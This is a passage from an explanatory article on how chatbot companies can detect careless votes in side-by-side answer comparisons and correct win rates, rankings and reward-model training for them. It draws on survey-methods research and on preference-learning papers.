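Shorter answers and highlighted differences make a comparison easier, but the company still can't tell which users compared the answers. SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a white paper from a society of workplace psychologists, calls low effort a well-studied threat to data quality, and survey researchers have several checks for it. Most of these checks depend on the researcher having written the questions, but in a chatbot the user writes them.

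### Trick questions

The simplest check is an instructed-response item, which tells people which answer to select, such as "Very Often" in Google's web surveys. Kung et al. (2018) say these items are very good at screening out careless respondents, citing a 2012 study by Meade and Craig. A trickier version hides the instruction in a longer text.

Oppenheimer, Meyvis and Davidenko (2009), in *Instructional manipulation checks*, gave 213 students a check that looked like an ordinary question about sports. The text told students to ignore the options and click on the title instead, and 46% failed to do so.

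The students had already said how much they would pay for a cold soda on the beach. Some were told it came from a fancy resort, and others from a run-down grocery store. People usually offer more for the resort's soda, but in the full sample the difference was not significant. Students who passed the check offered $3.04 for the resort's soda and $2.05 for the store's. Those who failed offered $2.43 for the resort's and $3.05 for the store's, a difference that could easily be chance, and including their careless answers had hidden a real effect.

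In a second experiment, 144 students had to repeat the check until they passed. Fifty failed at first, and 35 of them passed on the next attempt. Afterwards, even those fifty offered more for the resort's soda ($3.23 compared with $2.13). They apparently had the same tastes as the other students and had not been reading.

A chatbot could hide a similar instruction in its comparison prompt, but this would only test whether the user reads the prompt. Oppenheimer and colleagues warn that a check works only if people who skip it also skip the text that matters. A developer who has seen the prompt before may ignore its wording and still study both fixes. An instruction hidden inside the answers would better test whether the developer read them, but it would put a nonsensical line into text that the developer might paste into a live shop. Making people retry a failed check would keep them from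 their work until they proved they had read 1,000 words.

Oppenheimer and colleagues also worried that such a check might insult careful people and embarrass careless ones. They had received no complaints, but their participants took part for course credit or $10, whereas a chatbot user may be busy with a task such as repairing a shop.

Asking users whether they read both answers is unlikely to work. In the first soda experiment, students who failed the check said they were as motivated as those who passed, but they finished in 153 seconds on average, compared with 191 for those who passed. In the second experiment, however, students who failed at first said they were less motivated.

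### Planted errors and repeated comparisons

Companies that pay annotators can mix in "golden questions", to which they already know the right answer. Cai and Li point out that this doesn't suit comparison prompts because the company doesn't control what users ask. For example, it doesn't already know the right answer to the developer's question about the crash.

The company could test whether users read the answers by spoiling one of them, for example by replacing a fix with code that doesn't run. Suppose it does this in 1,000 comparisons, and 200 of the users click at random. About 100 of them choose the broken fix and are caught. The other 100 pass by luck, and anyone who only glances at both answers but notices the fault also passes. The 100 people who were caught continue with code that the company broke on purpose. The check does the most harm to users who are too rushed to notice the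 fault, and with a medical question the harm could be serious.

Accidental failures are safer to use. Some answers stop halfway, come in the wrong language or contain code that doesn't run. The company can find pairs with such an answer afterwards and check whether users chose it. This can catch users who didn't look at all, but the company can't tell from it who would have noticed a subtler mistake. Pairs of identical answers are also harmless, but they can't be used to catch anyone because neither choice is wrong.

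A survey can also ask the same question twice, several pages apart. Someone who clicks at random will give the same answer both times half the time, so one repeat catches only half of these people. It also misses users who glance at the answers and pick the longer one, since they will probably do so again. In a chatbot, each repeat interrupts the user again. Users can also have good reasons to change their choice. For example, a developer might choose the answer that uses a lock, then see the lock fail on a second server.

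### Combining several signs

Because every check misses some careless respondents, survey researchers often combine several signs of carelessness into one index. They might count skipped questions, contradictory answers, very short response times, and tables in which the respondent ticked the same column all the way down. A long questionnaire gives researchers dozens of chances to spot these signs, but a comparison prompt produces only one click, so there are no other answers to check it against.

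The company could look for patterns over many prompts, such as a user who always picks the left answer. If it places the answers at random, a careful user has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the left one ten times in a row. But among a million careful users with ten votes each, about 1,000 would do so by luck. The pattern is stronger evidence of carelessness if the user also voted within two seconds each time.

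### Setting a time threshold

Response time is the easiest of these checks to use in a chatbot, because it doesn't require an extra question or a known right answer. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) notes that the standard preference datasets for language models don't include it, and urges companies to start recording it.

Zhang and Conrad's *Speeding in Web Surveys* (2014) counted an answer as "speeding" if it took less than 300 milliseconds per word in the question, a rough reading speed. The threshold for a 20-word question was therefore six seconds. The 5,523 members of a Dutch survey panel sped on an average of 15 of the 54 questions.

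People who sped showed other signs of carelessness. One table listed eight statements about immigration, some favourable and some hostile, for respondents to agree or disagree with. Among people who sped on this table, 32.4% gave all eight the same rating, compared with 0.9% of the others.

The same rule gives a threshold of five minutes (1,000 × 0.3 seconds) for the developer's two 500-word answers. Almost everyone would fail, including people who rightly rejected an answer after its first paragraph. Survey respondents usually have to read the whole question to understand it, but the developer already knows the question and may need only part of each answer.

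A company could instead set a lower threshold at the time it takes to read the first 20 words of each answer, and an upper one at the time it takes to read both answers in full. Zhang and Conrad mention that college students typically read at about 200 milliseconds per word, and using this faster speed avoids accusing quick readers. For two answers totaling 1,000 words, the lower threshold is then 40 × 0.2 = 8 seconds, and the upper one is 1,000 × 0.2 = 200 seconds.

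| Length of each answer | First 20 words of both, at 200 ms per word | Both in full, at 200 ms per word | Both in full, at 300 ms per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 words | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 100 words | 8 seconds | 40 seconds | 1 minute |
| 500 words | 8 seconds | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 5 minutes |

A developer who clicks after four seconds has almost certainly not read the opening of both answers. One who clicks after a minute has had time to read about 300 of the 1,000 words and may have missed the ones that matter. One who takes four minutes could have read everything, but may have spent the time on something else.

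The choice of 20 words is a guess, but the company can check it against its own votes. If the stronger of two models wins about half of the votes cast within eight seconds and clearly more of the later ones, the threshold probably separates different kinds of vote. The company will need a different threshold for each product, because the seven-second median in Copilot Arena was enough time to read a few lines of code but would not be enough to read two essays.

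The company also has to decide when to start timing. Chatbots often display an answer gradually, and people read along. If the text takes 40 seconds to appear and the developer clicks five seconds later, the developer has had 45 seconds to read. If the company started timing only when the answers were complete, it would record five seconds and flag the vote as careless.

### What a fast click can mean

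Some users who click quickly have read enough to make an informed choice. A developer can reject a fix in two seconds if it is in the wrong programming language, and a user who needs only the command to restart a server can quickly pick the answer that gives it in the first line.

Zhang and Conrad stress that a quick response can reflect a firm opinion. In one study they cite, people who kept their opinion after hearing a counterargument had answered faster than those who changed it. Zhang and Conrad used their threshold to find people who were fast unusually often, not to judge single answers.

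*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the link between speed and strength of preference to learn more from each choice. It relies on the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of choosing between two options. The model treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence. The balance of evidence starts at zero and drifts towards the preferred answer at a speed $v$, with random fluctuations on the way. The person decides once the balance reaches a boundary at distance $a$ on either side. With the size of the fluctuations set to 1,

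$$P(\text{chooses preferred answer}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}$$

$$\text{average decision time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

A strong preference means a high $v$, so the person reaches the boundary quickly and usually on the right side. But a person can also decide quickly because $a$ is small, which means they are content with little evidence. The model gives these results for three imaginary users, in arbitrary units of time:

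| User | $v$ | $a$ | Chooses preferred answer | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with a clear preference | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.9 |
| Careful, with a slight preference | 0.1 | 2 | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hasty, with a slight preference | 0.1 | 1.4 | 57% | 1.9 |

The careful user with a clear preference and the hasty user with a slight one take equally long, so the company can't tell them apart by time alone, even though the hasty user's choice is not much better than a coin flip. The method in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* can estimate $a$ from the response times, but it assumes that everyone has the same $a$. That assumption may be reasonable for paid annotators who follow the same instructions, but it is much less reasonable for chatbot users, some of whom are in a hurry.

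The model also covers only the decision, not the reading. People comparing two long answers presumably spend most of the time reading, so a slow vote may just mean the answers were long. *ResponseRank* (2025) reduces this kind of problem by treating response times as noisy and comparing them only locally, where they are more likely to mean the same thing. For a chatbot, this could mean comparing a user's time with the same user's times on answers of similar length. *ResponseRank* predicted preferences more accurately than methods that used only the choices, but the paper does not test it in large-scale training of language models.

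### Slow clicks and fast people

A user who takes ten minutes to choose may have left to make coffee. The company could count only the time when the chatbot is in view, but then a developer who spent those ten minutes testing both fixes in a code editor would seem to have barely read the answers, despite comparing them more thoroughly than someone who stayed on the page.

Users who take longer to answer don't necessarily give better labels. Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, note that some slow survey respondents are trying in good faith to answer a question that is too hard for them.

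If the company discards fast votes, it will lose more votes from some groups of users than from others. In the Dutch survey, more than 40% of people aged 18–34 were among the fastest quarter in both halves of the questionnaire, compared with less than 5% of those aged 65 and over. Speeding was as strongly associated with giving identical ratings among the young as among the old, so the young were not simply quicker readers. But discarding the fast votes would shift the win rate towards the preferences of older users.

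The company must also decide whether to judge each vote or each user. Zhang and Conrad found that respondents' speed was fairly stable, since 65% of the fastest quarter in the first half of the survey stayed in the fastest quarter in the second half. *Exploring the Effects of Removing 'Too Fast' Responses and Respondents* (Greszki, Meyer and Schoen, 2015) used data from nine online surveys and found that each person's speed varied considerably within a survey. It recommends checking single pages as well as whole respondents. The two findings are compatible, because a person can be faster than most on average and still slow down for some questions. A chatbot user may click quickly through comparisons of recipes but study every line when comparing code, so a company that blocked users after a few fast votes could lose some of its best labels.

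Conrad and colleagues tried to prevent fast answers rather than discard them. In six experiments, they showed people who answered faster than 350 milliseconds per word a message pointing this out and asking whether they wanted to reconsider. The message reduced speeding by 10–24%, and few people quit. But in the experiment that tested accuracy with simple maths questions, 22.6% of those in the message group got at least six of the seven right, compared with 22.0% of the others. Only people with a middling level of education became more accurate. In a chatbot, the message would also be a second interruption for users who were already trying to get past the preference prompt.

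Asking people at the start to commit to reading carefully worked somewhat better. When Conrad and colleagues did this, 99% agreed, and those asked sped on an average of 2.0 out of seven questions, compared with 2.4 for those not asked. Among college graduates, the share who got at least six questions right rose from 26.8% to 38.8%. A chatbot could make a similar request when it offers users an early chance to skip, though they are less committed than members of a survey panel.

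### Scrolling, copying and carrying on

A chatbot can also record what users do before and after they vote. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) mention these records as a possible way to estimate the quality of votes, but they did not test the idea.

Scroll data is most useful for showing what a user can't have read. If the answers are stacked on a phone and the second one never appeared on the screen, the user didn't compare them. Scrolling to the end of both answers doesn't show that the user read them, because they may have scrolled only to find the buttons. Short answers may need no scrolling at all.

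Copying shows that the user found something worth using. If a developer copies code from the second answer but votes for the first, the vote may be a mistake or a default pick. A developer who copies from the first answer and votes for it may still have taken the first fix that looked usable without reading the second answer. People who ask for advice or an explanation may have no reason to copy anything.

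Continuing with the chosen answer is, by itself, weak evidence that the user read the answers, since the chatbot normally continues from that answer anyway. The user's next message may show whether the answer worked, but users can pick a working fix at random or a failing one after careful reading.

These records would also reveal a lot about how people work, so the company should explain what it collects, especially to users who saw the prompt only because it appeared in the middle of their task.

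### Careless votes and differences of taste

Even a detailed record of behaviour can't always separate a careless vote from a careful one. Zhao and colleagues call votes "apathetic" when people have no incentive to judge carefully, and "arbitrary" when people do their best with a question that has no clear best answer, such as how to improve public transport. If careful readers split evenly between two answers, their votes will look the same as random ones.

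To show how little careful people may agree, the researchers recruited four computer science undergraduates who were enthusiastic about the subject. They gave the students unlimited time and let them ask for clarification. The students judged four models' answers to questions such as "How can the education system be improved?", giving separate verdicts on thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style.

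Zhao and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if everyone always agrees and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. The 20 values, one for each of four pairs of models on each of the five criteria, ranged from about −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged 0.06. Five were below zero. (The published values are 100 times larger, but they must be percentages because kappa can't exceed 1.) If people choose each of two options equally often, a kappa of 0.06 means that two people agree about 53% of the time. Agreement was low even when one model was much stronger than the other.

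The study was small, and its questions were chosen to be subjective. The students would surely have agreed more about whether a fix stops a shop from crashing. They also hadn't asked the questions themselves, and someone who needs ideas for a speech to teachers has a better basis for choosing than a student with no use for the answer. But people ask chatbots many open-ended questions, and the study gives good reason not to treat disagreement on these as a sign of carelessness.

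A filter that removes users who often disagree with the majority could remove careful users before ones who answer at random. Suppose most people prefer the longer answer in each of ten comparisons. A user who reads everything and always prefers the shorter answer never agrees with the majority, while a user who flips a coin agrees about five times.

Usually only one person sees each pair, so to find out whether others disagree, the company would have to show the pair to paid annotators, who may know less about the request than the user does. The company could limit this check to requests with testable answers, such as code or arithmetic, but a user who reads code carefully may still skim essays.

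Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes are useful and should be kept. If the leading models do equally well on many everyday requests, a ranking should reflect that. Removing those votes would make the models look more different than they are to the people who use them.

### Rankings and written reasons

Zhao and colleagues suggest looking for careless users instead of individual careless votes. People who disagree about particular answers tend to agree more about which models are better overall, so the company could compare each user's ranking of the models with everyone else's.

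However, this check takes many votes per person. Suppose careful users choose a new model's answer over an old model's 60% of the time. After 11 votes each, about 75% of careful users will have chosen the new model more often, but so will 50% of users who choose at random. A user who sees one prompt a month would need almost a year to cast those votes. Ranking more than two models would take even longer, and a careful user with unusual tastes could still end up with an unusual ranking.

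They also suggest asking people for a written reason. This could make careless users think again or decide not to vote, and it gives the company something to check. A reason such as "The other fix fails if I add a second server" is strong evidence that the developer read both answers, while "More detailed" could come from someone who only looked at how long the answers were.

Typing a 20-word reason takes about 30 seconds at 40 words a minute, and probably longer on a phone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such requests could overburden users. If the company required a reason every time, the users with the most urgent problems would presumably be the first to leave or type nonsense. A menu of reasons would be quicker, but users could choose a reason as carelessly as they choose an answer.

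The company could limit the burden by asking one in 20 voters, chosen at random, for a reason and letting them decline. David Young, who complained about the prompts on OpenAI's forum, wanted a comment box, so some users would welcome the chance to explain. But those who accept are likely to be more careful than those who decline, so the company can't use their reasons to judge how carefully everyone else voted.

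## Estimating the share of low-effort answers and correcting the win rate

A company can correct a win rate for careless votes without knowing which votes were careless. If it knows roughly what share were careless, and those votes favour neither model, it can use the recorded win rate to estimate the one careful users would have produced, though both conditions are hard to meet.

### The attentiveness model

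Cai and Li describe each user with one number, attentiveness (η, the Greek letter eta). A user with an η of 0 flips a coin, and a user with an η of 1 follows real preference every time. For anyone in between, η is in effect the share of comparisons that the user really judges, with coin flips for the rest. If μ is model A's win rate among fully attentive users, then

$$P(\text{user chooses A}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

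Suppose attentive users would choose A 70% of the time and η is 0.5. Half of the votes favour A by 70 to 30 and the other half split evenly, so A wins 60% of the total. To correct the win rate, the company reverses the calculation:

$$\mu = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\text{observed win rate} - \tfrac{1}{2}}{\eta}$$

The formula for default picks in Copilot Arena has the same form, with 1 − q in place of η.

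Careless votes pull the win rate towards 50%, so the company needs more labels to detect that one model is better. The number grows with 1/η², so an η of 0.5 requires about four times as many labels as an η of 1. The table shows how many labels a company needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, at the usual 5% significance level.

| Average attentiveness (η) | Observed win rate | Labels needed |
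|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | about 780 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | about 3,100 |
| 0.2 | 51% | about 19,600 |

The correction doesn't restore the precision lost to low-effort answers. With 10,000 labels and an η of 0.5, it raises an observed win rate of 60% to 70%, but it also doubles the margin of error, from about one percentage point to about two.

### Random votes and rankings

Random votes can also change a model's rank. Zhao and colleagues ranked 64 models using about 55,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, as Arena's website was then called, and treated that ranking as correct. They then replaced some of the votes with random ones and checked how the ranks of three models changed. With 10% random votes, Llama-2-13b-chat rose from 39th to 34th, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 fell from 36th to 41st, and Llama-2-7b-chat stayed in 21st.

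With 10% random votes, η is 0.9, which lowers a win rate of 60% only to 59%, so a shift of five places is less serious than it sounds. The three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the votes, or fewer than 2,000 votes each on average. Replacing a tenth of 1,800 votes with coin flips typically moves a model's win rate by about half a percentage point by chance. If that is enough to move a model five places, its neighbours in the ranking must have been almost equally strong. Chance would also explain why Llama-2-13b-chat fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%.

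The simulation can't show how much damage random voting does in practice, because the 10% is an assumption. Zhao and colleagues say they can't estimate the real share of apathetic users, since nobody has studied how the average visitor to such a site behaves.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) uses the same set of Arena votes to look for the smallest changes that would alter a ranking. Reversing three votes changed the top model, but only when the researchers chose those votes for their influence. Changing as many as 30 randomly chosen votes barely affected the overall order. Thirty votes are only about 0.05% of the data, so this result doesn't contradict the larger shifts in Zhao and colleagues' simulation.

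Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test, in which one model had to overtake another by more than the margin of error. That took 13 times as many changes on average. A company choosing between two models should look at the win rate and its margin of error, because a model can gain or lose several places without a meaningful change in either.

### Why the win rate alone doesn't reveal attentiveness

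An observed win rate of 60% fits very different combinations of attentiveness and quality:

- All users are fully attentive (η = 1), and they prefer A 60% of the time.
- Half of the votes are coin flips (η = 0.5), and attentive users prefer A 70% of the time.
- Four in five votes are coin flips (η = 0.2), and attentive users prefer A every time.

Collecting more votes doesn't help, because even a million would only confirm that the win rate is 60%. The company needs other information about μ. For example, if it is confident that attentive users would choose A at most 70% of the time, η must be at least 0.5.

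Cai and Li suggest asking engineers or language experts to judge a few dozen comparisons. If these judges prefer A 70% of the time, the observed win rate of 60% implies an η of 0.5. But with 50 expert labels, the margin of error is about 13 points, so μ could be anywhere from 57% to 83% and η from 0.3 to 1. With 1,000 labels, the range for η narrows to about 0.44–0.58.

A rough value of μ may be enough for a company to tell which users are more attentive, but correcting a win rate requires a more precise one. In one of Cai and Li's simulations, the method identified the attentive half of users about as well with a loose prior belief about μ as with its exact value.

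The experts may also have different preferences from users. If experts prefer A 80% of the time and attentive users prefer it 70% of the time, the company will estimate η as 0.33 instead of 0.5, mistaking some of the difference in taste for carelessness. This is awkward because the method relies on users as the best judges of answers to their own questions.

Using experts to correct the win rate is also somewhat circular. Once they have measured μ for a pair of models, the company has the number it wanted and doesn't need the users' votes. The expert labels save work only if the company can reuse the estimate of η for other pairs. It might find an η of 0.5 for one pair and use it to correct another pair's observed win rate from 53% to 56%. This assumes that users were equally attentive to both pairs, which is doubtful if one pair's answers were much longer.

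### Estimating each user's attentiveness

Cai and Li mainly aim to find attentive users so that a company can train on their labels. Their method starts by comparing two models of unequal quality. Careful users choose the better model's answers more often than careless users do, and the company can track how often each user chooses them. If both answers came from the same model, careful and careless users would both choose either answer about half the time.

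The company then estimates each user's attentiveness with expectation-maximization, a procedure that alternates between sorting users into groups and revising the description of each group. The simplest version has two groups, attentive and casual. Suppose μ is 0.74 and the company first guesses that half of its users are attentive, with an η of 0.9, and half are casual, with an η of 0.2. An attentive user would then choose the better model 71.6% of the time and a casual user 54.8% of the time.

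Suppose two users have each voted 50 times, and one chose the better model 37 times while the other chose it 27 times. In the expectation step, the company calculates how likely each user is to belong to each group. Under its initial guesses, the user with 37 votes for the better model has a 98% chance of being attentive, and the user with 27 has a 3% chance.

In the maximization step, the company uses these probabilities to update its estimates. It counts the user with 37 votes almost entirely towards the attentive group and the other user almost entirely towards the casual group. If these were its only users, its estimate would rise from 0.9 to about 0.98 for the attentive group and fall from 0.2 to about 0.18 for the casual group. The company repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. With real data, it would do this for hundreds of users and also update its estimate of how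 many are attentive.

Cai and Li tested the procedure on simulated users, of whom 60% had an η of 0.4 and 40% had an η of 0.98. With 200 users and 50 labels each, the largest error among the three estimates was 12%. It fell to 5% with 400 users, and to 0.5% with 800 users and 200 labels each. The estimates were less accurate when attentiveness varied smoothly between users instead of falling into two groups. In that case, the error was 15% with 400 users and 50 labels each.

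These simulated users followed the formula by design, and the procedure used the true value of μ. The results show that the calculation works if people behave as the model assumes, but they don't show that real people behave that way.

### How many votes per user?

The main practical obstacle is getting 50 labels from each user. When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user has a 41% chance (0.74³) of choosing the better model three times in a row, and a user who clicks at random has a 12.5% chance (0.5³). Three votes for the better model are therefore only 3.2 times as likely to come from a fully attentive user as from a random clicker, given equal numbers of each. If one of the three votes goes to the weaker model, the ratio drops to 1.1, which is almost no evidence.

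Fifty votes are much more informative. An attentive user will typically choose the better model 37 times out of 50, which favours "attentive" by about 400 to 1. But few people cast that many votes. Scale AI reports that about 60% of SEAL Showdown's participants made three comparisons or fewer, and that users with fewer than 20 comparisons accounted for 95.3% of the total. A ChatGPT user who saw one prompt a month would need more than four years to reach 50.

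Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem with real votes in *am-ELO*, a method that also estimates each voter's reliability together with the models' strengths. They started with 33,000 Arena conversations from about 13,000 IP addresses, but excluded anyone with fewer than 50 votes because small samples made the estimates unstable. That left 42 people and 4,321 votes, about 13% of the data.

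For those 42 people, the method predicted votes slightly better than one that treated all voters alike. It uses a different formula from Cai and Li's:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta\,(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here θ is the voter's ability, and $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the strengths of the models. A voter with a low θ misses small differences but still usually notices large ones. In Cai and Li's model, a user with an η of 0.5 picks at random half the time, however bad one of the answers is. The *am-ELO* formula seems a better fit for someone who skims, and Cai and Li's for someone who sometimes clicks without looking. Both methods can misclassify unusual taste as carelessness, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs mainly measures how well a voter can tell models apart and how much they agree with other voters.

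Outside researchers often can't use either method. For example, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyses Arena data that it describes as lacking voter identities.

A company would need fewer votes if it compared models that differed more. In Cai and Li's tests, μ was 0.98 for a pair in which one model was much smaller than the other. (Both this figure and the 0.74 come from a reward model, not human judges.) With such a pair, even one vote for the weaker model favours "random" by 25 to 1. But the company would have to keep showing people answers from a model it knew to be bad. It would learn very little from the comparisons it cares about, which are often between similar models. With a μ of 0.55, 50 votes from an attentive user typically favour "attentive" by only 1.3 to 1.

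The method also assumes that μ is the same for every user. Suppose the better model is much stronger at code but only slightly stronger at recipes. A careful user who asks only about recipes might choose it 55% of the time. If the company expects 74%, it will give this user an η of about 0.2. Cai and Li suggest grouping users who ask about similar subjects, or using a reward model to estimate μ for each user. They also acknowledge that each person's attentiveness probably varies and may, for example, fall when the answers are long.

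A company that only wants to correct its win rate can avoid some of these problems, because it needs the average η, not each user's. If it knows μ, it can estimate that average from a single vote by each of several thousand people.

### Asking the same question twice

Survey researchers have a correction that doesn't require knowing μ. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (2026), Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues studied surveys in which people choose between two profiles, such as political candidates with different policies and backgrounds. They reran eight published studies with new respondents. After five choices, each respondent saw the first pair again with the left and right profiles swapped.

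People chose the same profile both times in 73.0–80.7% of cases, depending on the study, averaging 77%. If everyone had clicked at random, the figure would have been 50%.

To turn this reliability figure into a correction, Clayton and colleagues assume that each person really prefers one of the profiles but chooses the other by mistake with probability τ (tau). The person's two choices agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

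$$\text{reliability} = (1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2 = 1 - 2\tau(1-\tau)$$

A reliability of 75% gives a τ of about 0.15, which means that about 15% of choices are the opposite of what the person prefers. The corrected result is

$$\text{corrected share} = \frac{\text{observed share} - \tau}{1 - 2\tau}$$

For an observed win rate of 60%, this gives 64%. The formula is equivalent to Cai and Li's if η = 1 − 2τ, because a coin flip picks the wrong answer only half the time. A reliability of 75% therefore corresponds to an η of about 0.71.

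A low reliability figure can reflect a hard choice rather than low effort. Clayton and colleagues had already removed people who failed an attention check, and found little evidence that inattention explained the inconsistent choices. In another of their surveys, people repeated their answers 87–97% of the time on simple questions about party and policy, compared with 79.5% when choosing between candidates. Weighing several attributes is hard, and so is comparing two long answers. The correction can still be useful, but a company shouldn't report an η of 0.71 as "29% of our users clicked at random".

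Repeating a comparison would also be harder in a chatbot. The method assumes that people make their second choice independently of the first, and none of the 9,472 survey respondents reported noticing the repeated question. But a developer who was shown the same two fixes again would probably remember comparing them. The company could recruit volunteers to make several comparisons in a row, but they would probably be more careful than ordinary users, so the correction would be too small.

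The correction is also too small if some people are much less careful than others. Suppose 70% of users always choose the answer they prefer and 30% click at random. The careful users always repeat their choice and the random clickers repeat theirs half the time, so the reliability is 85%. The formula then gives an η of 0.84, although the true average is 0.70. If μ is 70%, the company will observe a win rate of 64% and correct it to only 67%.

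In the surveys, reliability varied between people and was often lower among younger, male and non-white respondents. Clayton and colleagues therefore recommend estimating it separately for each group that researchers want to compare. Correcting for these differences can reverse a result. Suppose a new model wins 56% of votes on phones and 60% on computers, so it seems more popular with computer users. If η is 0.4 on phones and 0.9 on computers, the corrected win rates are 65% on phones and 61% on computers. When Clayton and colleagues corrected thousands of differences between groups in the eight studies, about 5% changed direction.

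### Differences of taste between models

It is risky for companies to look for inattention by checking whether votes between two models are closer to even than their Bradley–Terry scores predict, because votes can also differ from those predictions when the models are related. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between related models, such as two versions or two sizes of the same model, were more one-sided than the scores predicted. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of the votes that picked a winner, but their results against other models implied only 60.3%.

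If limited attention were the main source of noise, the opposite should happen. Similar answers are harder to tell apart, so a hurried voter should be more likely to pick one at random. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that voters compare similar answers on the few details where they differ, so the better one wins more consistently. A choice between very different answers depends more on taste.

Voters also called ties more often between two versions of the same model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). If voters had to pick a winner, many of these ties would presumably become arbitrary clicks and hide part of the effect. When the researchers counted ties as half a win for each model, votes between versions were still more decisive than expected, but the difference was about half as large.

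A company that read these results as a measure of attention would conclude that voters are about 1.4 times as attentive when comparing the two Llama models as when comparing the average pair. If it then adjusted the votes between unrelated models to make them equally decisive, it would be treating ordinary disagreement about taste as carelessness.

### When more votes don't help

Attention probably does differ between some pairs of models, which can make even their ranking wrong. Suppose attentive users prefer model A to model C 80% of the time and model B to model C 70% of the time. When A and C are compared, both write long answers that few people read, so η is 0.2 and A wins only 56% of votes. Users read the comparisons between B and C more carefully, so η is 0.9 and B wins 68%. If the company never compares A and B, it will rank B higher. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains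 a similar example, in which attention is ten times as high for one pair as for another and the Bradley–Terry scores reverse the true order.

In that example, careless votes are still random. The problem is worse when users in a hurry all take the same shortcut, such as picking the longer answer. Suppose attentive users prefer A 60% of the time, but half of all votes come from people who simply pick the longer answer, and B's answer is longer in 80% of comparisons. Out of 1,000 votes, the 500 careful ones divide 300 to 200 in favour of A. The other 500 divide 400 to 100 in favour of B. A's win rate is

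$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.40$$

Model A is better but loses by 20 points. Collecting more votes makes the company mistakenly more certain that B is better, because the margin of error shrinks from about three points with 1,000 votes to about 0.1 with a million. With these numbers, A loses its lead once a quarter of the votes go to the longer answer regardless of quality.

Real users may not follow length so strictly, but the results from SEAL Showdown suggest that a strong pull towards length is realistic.

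None of the corrections in this section would fix the result. If the company knew that half of its votes were careless and applied the formula with an η of 0.5, its estimate of A's win rate would move from 40% to 30%, further from the true 60%. Asking the same question twice wouldn't reveal the problem either, since these users would repeat their choice.

Cai and Li's method could even select these users as the most attentive. It pairs a strong model with a weaker one, and if the strong model's answers are longer in 80% of comparisons, someone who always picks the longer answer will choose the strong model's answer 40 times out of 50. With a μ of 0.74, that result favours "attentive" over "random" by about 9,000 to 1, even if the person read neither answer. To reduce this risk, the company could estimate attentiveness only from pairs with answers of similar length.

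A small number of careful judgments can be more informative than a million clicks. If the company pays people to read 1,000 randomly selected pairs properly and they prefer A 60% of the time, the margin of error is three points, which is enough to show that A is ahead. The result also shows that something other than random clicking affected the users' votes, because with a μ of 60%, random clicks can lower the win rate to 50% but not to 40%.

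A weaker bias is harder to recognise. If B's answers were longer in 60% of comparisons instead of 80%, A's observed win rate would be exactly 50%. The company would then estimate an η of 0 and conclude that all its users had clicked at random, although half had read both answers.

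## Training on the labels: filter, weight or discard

A company can correct a win rate if it knows roughly how many votes were careless. Correcting for them in training is harder, because a reward model or DPO learns from each label separately. The company can keep all the labels, drop some users or votes, give some labels less weight, or use a training method that allows for errors. Which of these works depends on why the labels are wrong.

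### What a model learns from low-effort labels

Random votes weaken the preferences a reward model learns. Suppose 80% of careful readers would choose the database transaction over the lock as a fix for the developer's shop. A reward model trained on enough of their choices would score the transaction 1.39 points higher. If half of all votes are random, the transaction wins only 65% of the time and the gap falls to 0.62 points. The model still ranks the transaction higher, but a chatbot trained on these scores gains less by writing the better fix. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that standard DPO treats every label as correct, so it can also overfit to individual mistakes.

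Default picks have the same effect if the company places the answers at random. A reward model scores each answer's text and has no information about its position, so it can't learn that the left answer is better. But if a new model's answers usually appeared on the left, default picks of the left answer would train the reward model to favour that model's style.

If enough users skim and pick the longer answer, the reward model scores longer answers higher even where careful readers prefer the shorter one. As with win rates, collecting more labels only reinforces this bias. The reward model can learn to favour headings or a confident tone in the same way. A chatbot trained on its scores may write longer answers than any that users compared.

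### How much random error training can tolerate

A user with an attentiveness of η gives wrong labels at a rate of

$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

If half of the votes are coin flips, about 25% of the labels are wrong.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, tested how much such errors matter. They used DPO to train a small language model to summarise Reddit posts and to continue conversations. A larger model's scores determined which answer in each pair was better. The researchers then made some labels wrong and measured how often the trained model beat its untrained version.

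While the error rate was at most 30%, each increase of 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20–30 points. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but made the model worse when 50% were. An error rate of 30% corresponds to random clicks in 60% of votes, so a company with plenty of labels can tolerate many of them. Gao and colleagues also tried to limit the damage by keeping the trained model closer to the original, but this generally didn't help.

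### Dropping labels or giving them less weight

A label from a half-attentive user still has some value. The number of labels a company needs grows with 1/η², so four labels from users with an η of 0.5 are worth about as much as one from a fully attentive user. For 1,000 labels comparing two models of similar quality, the table shows how many labels from fully attentive users would give an equally precise win rate.

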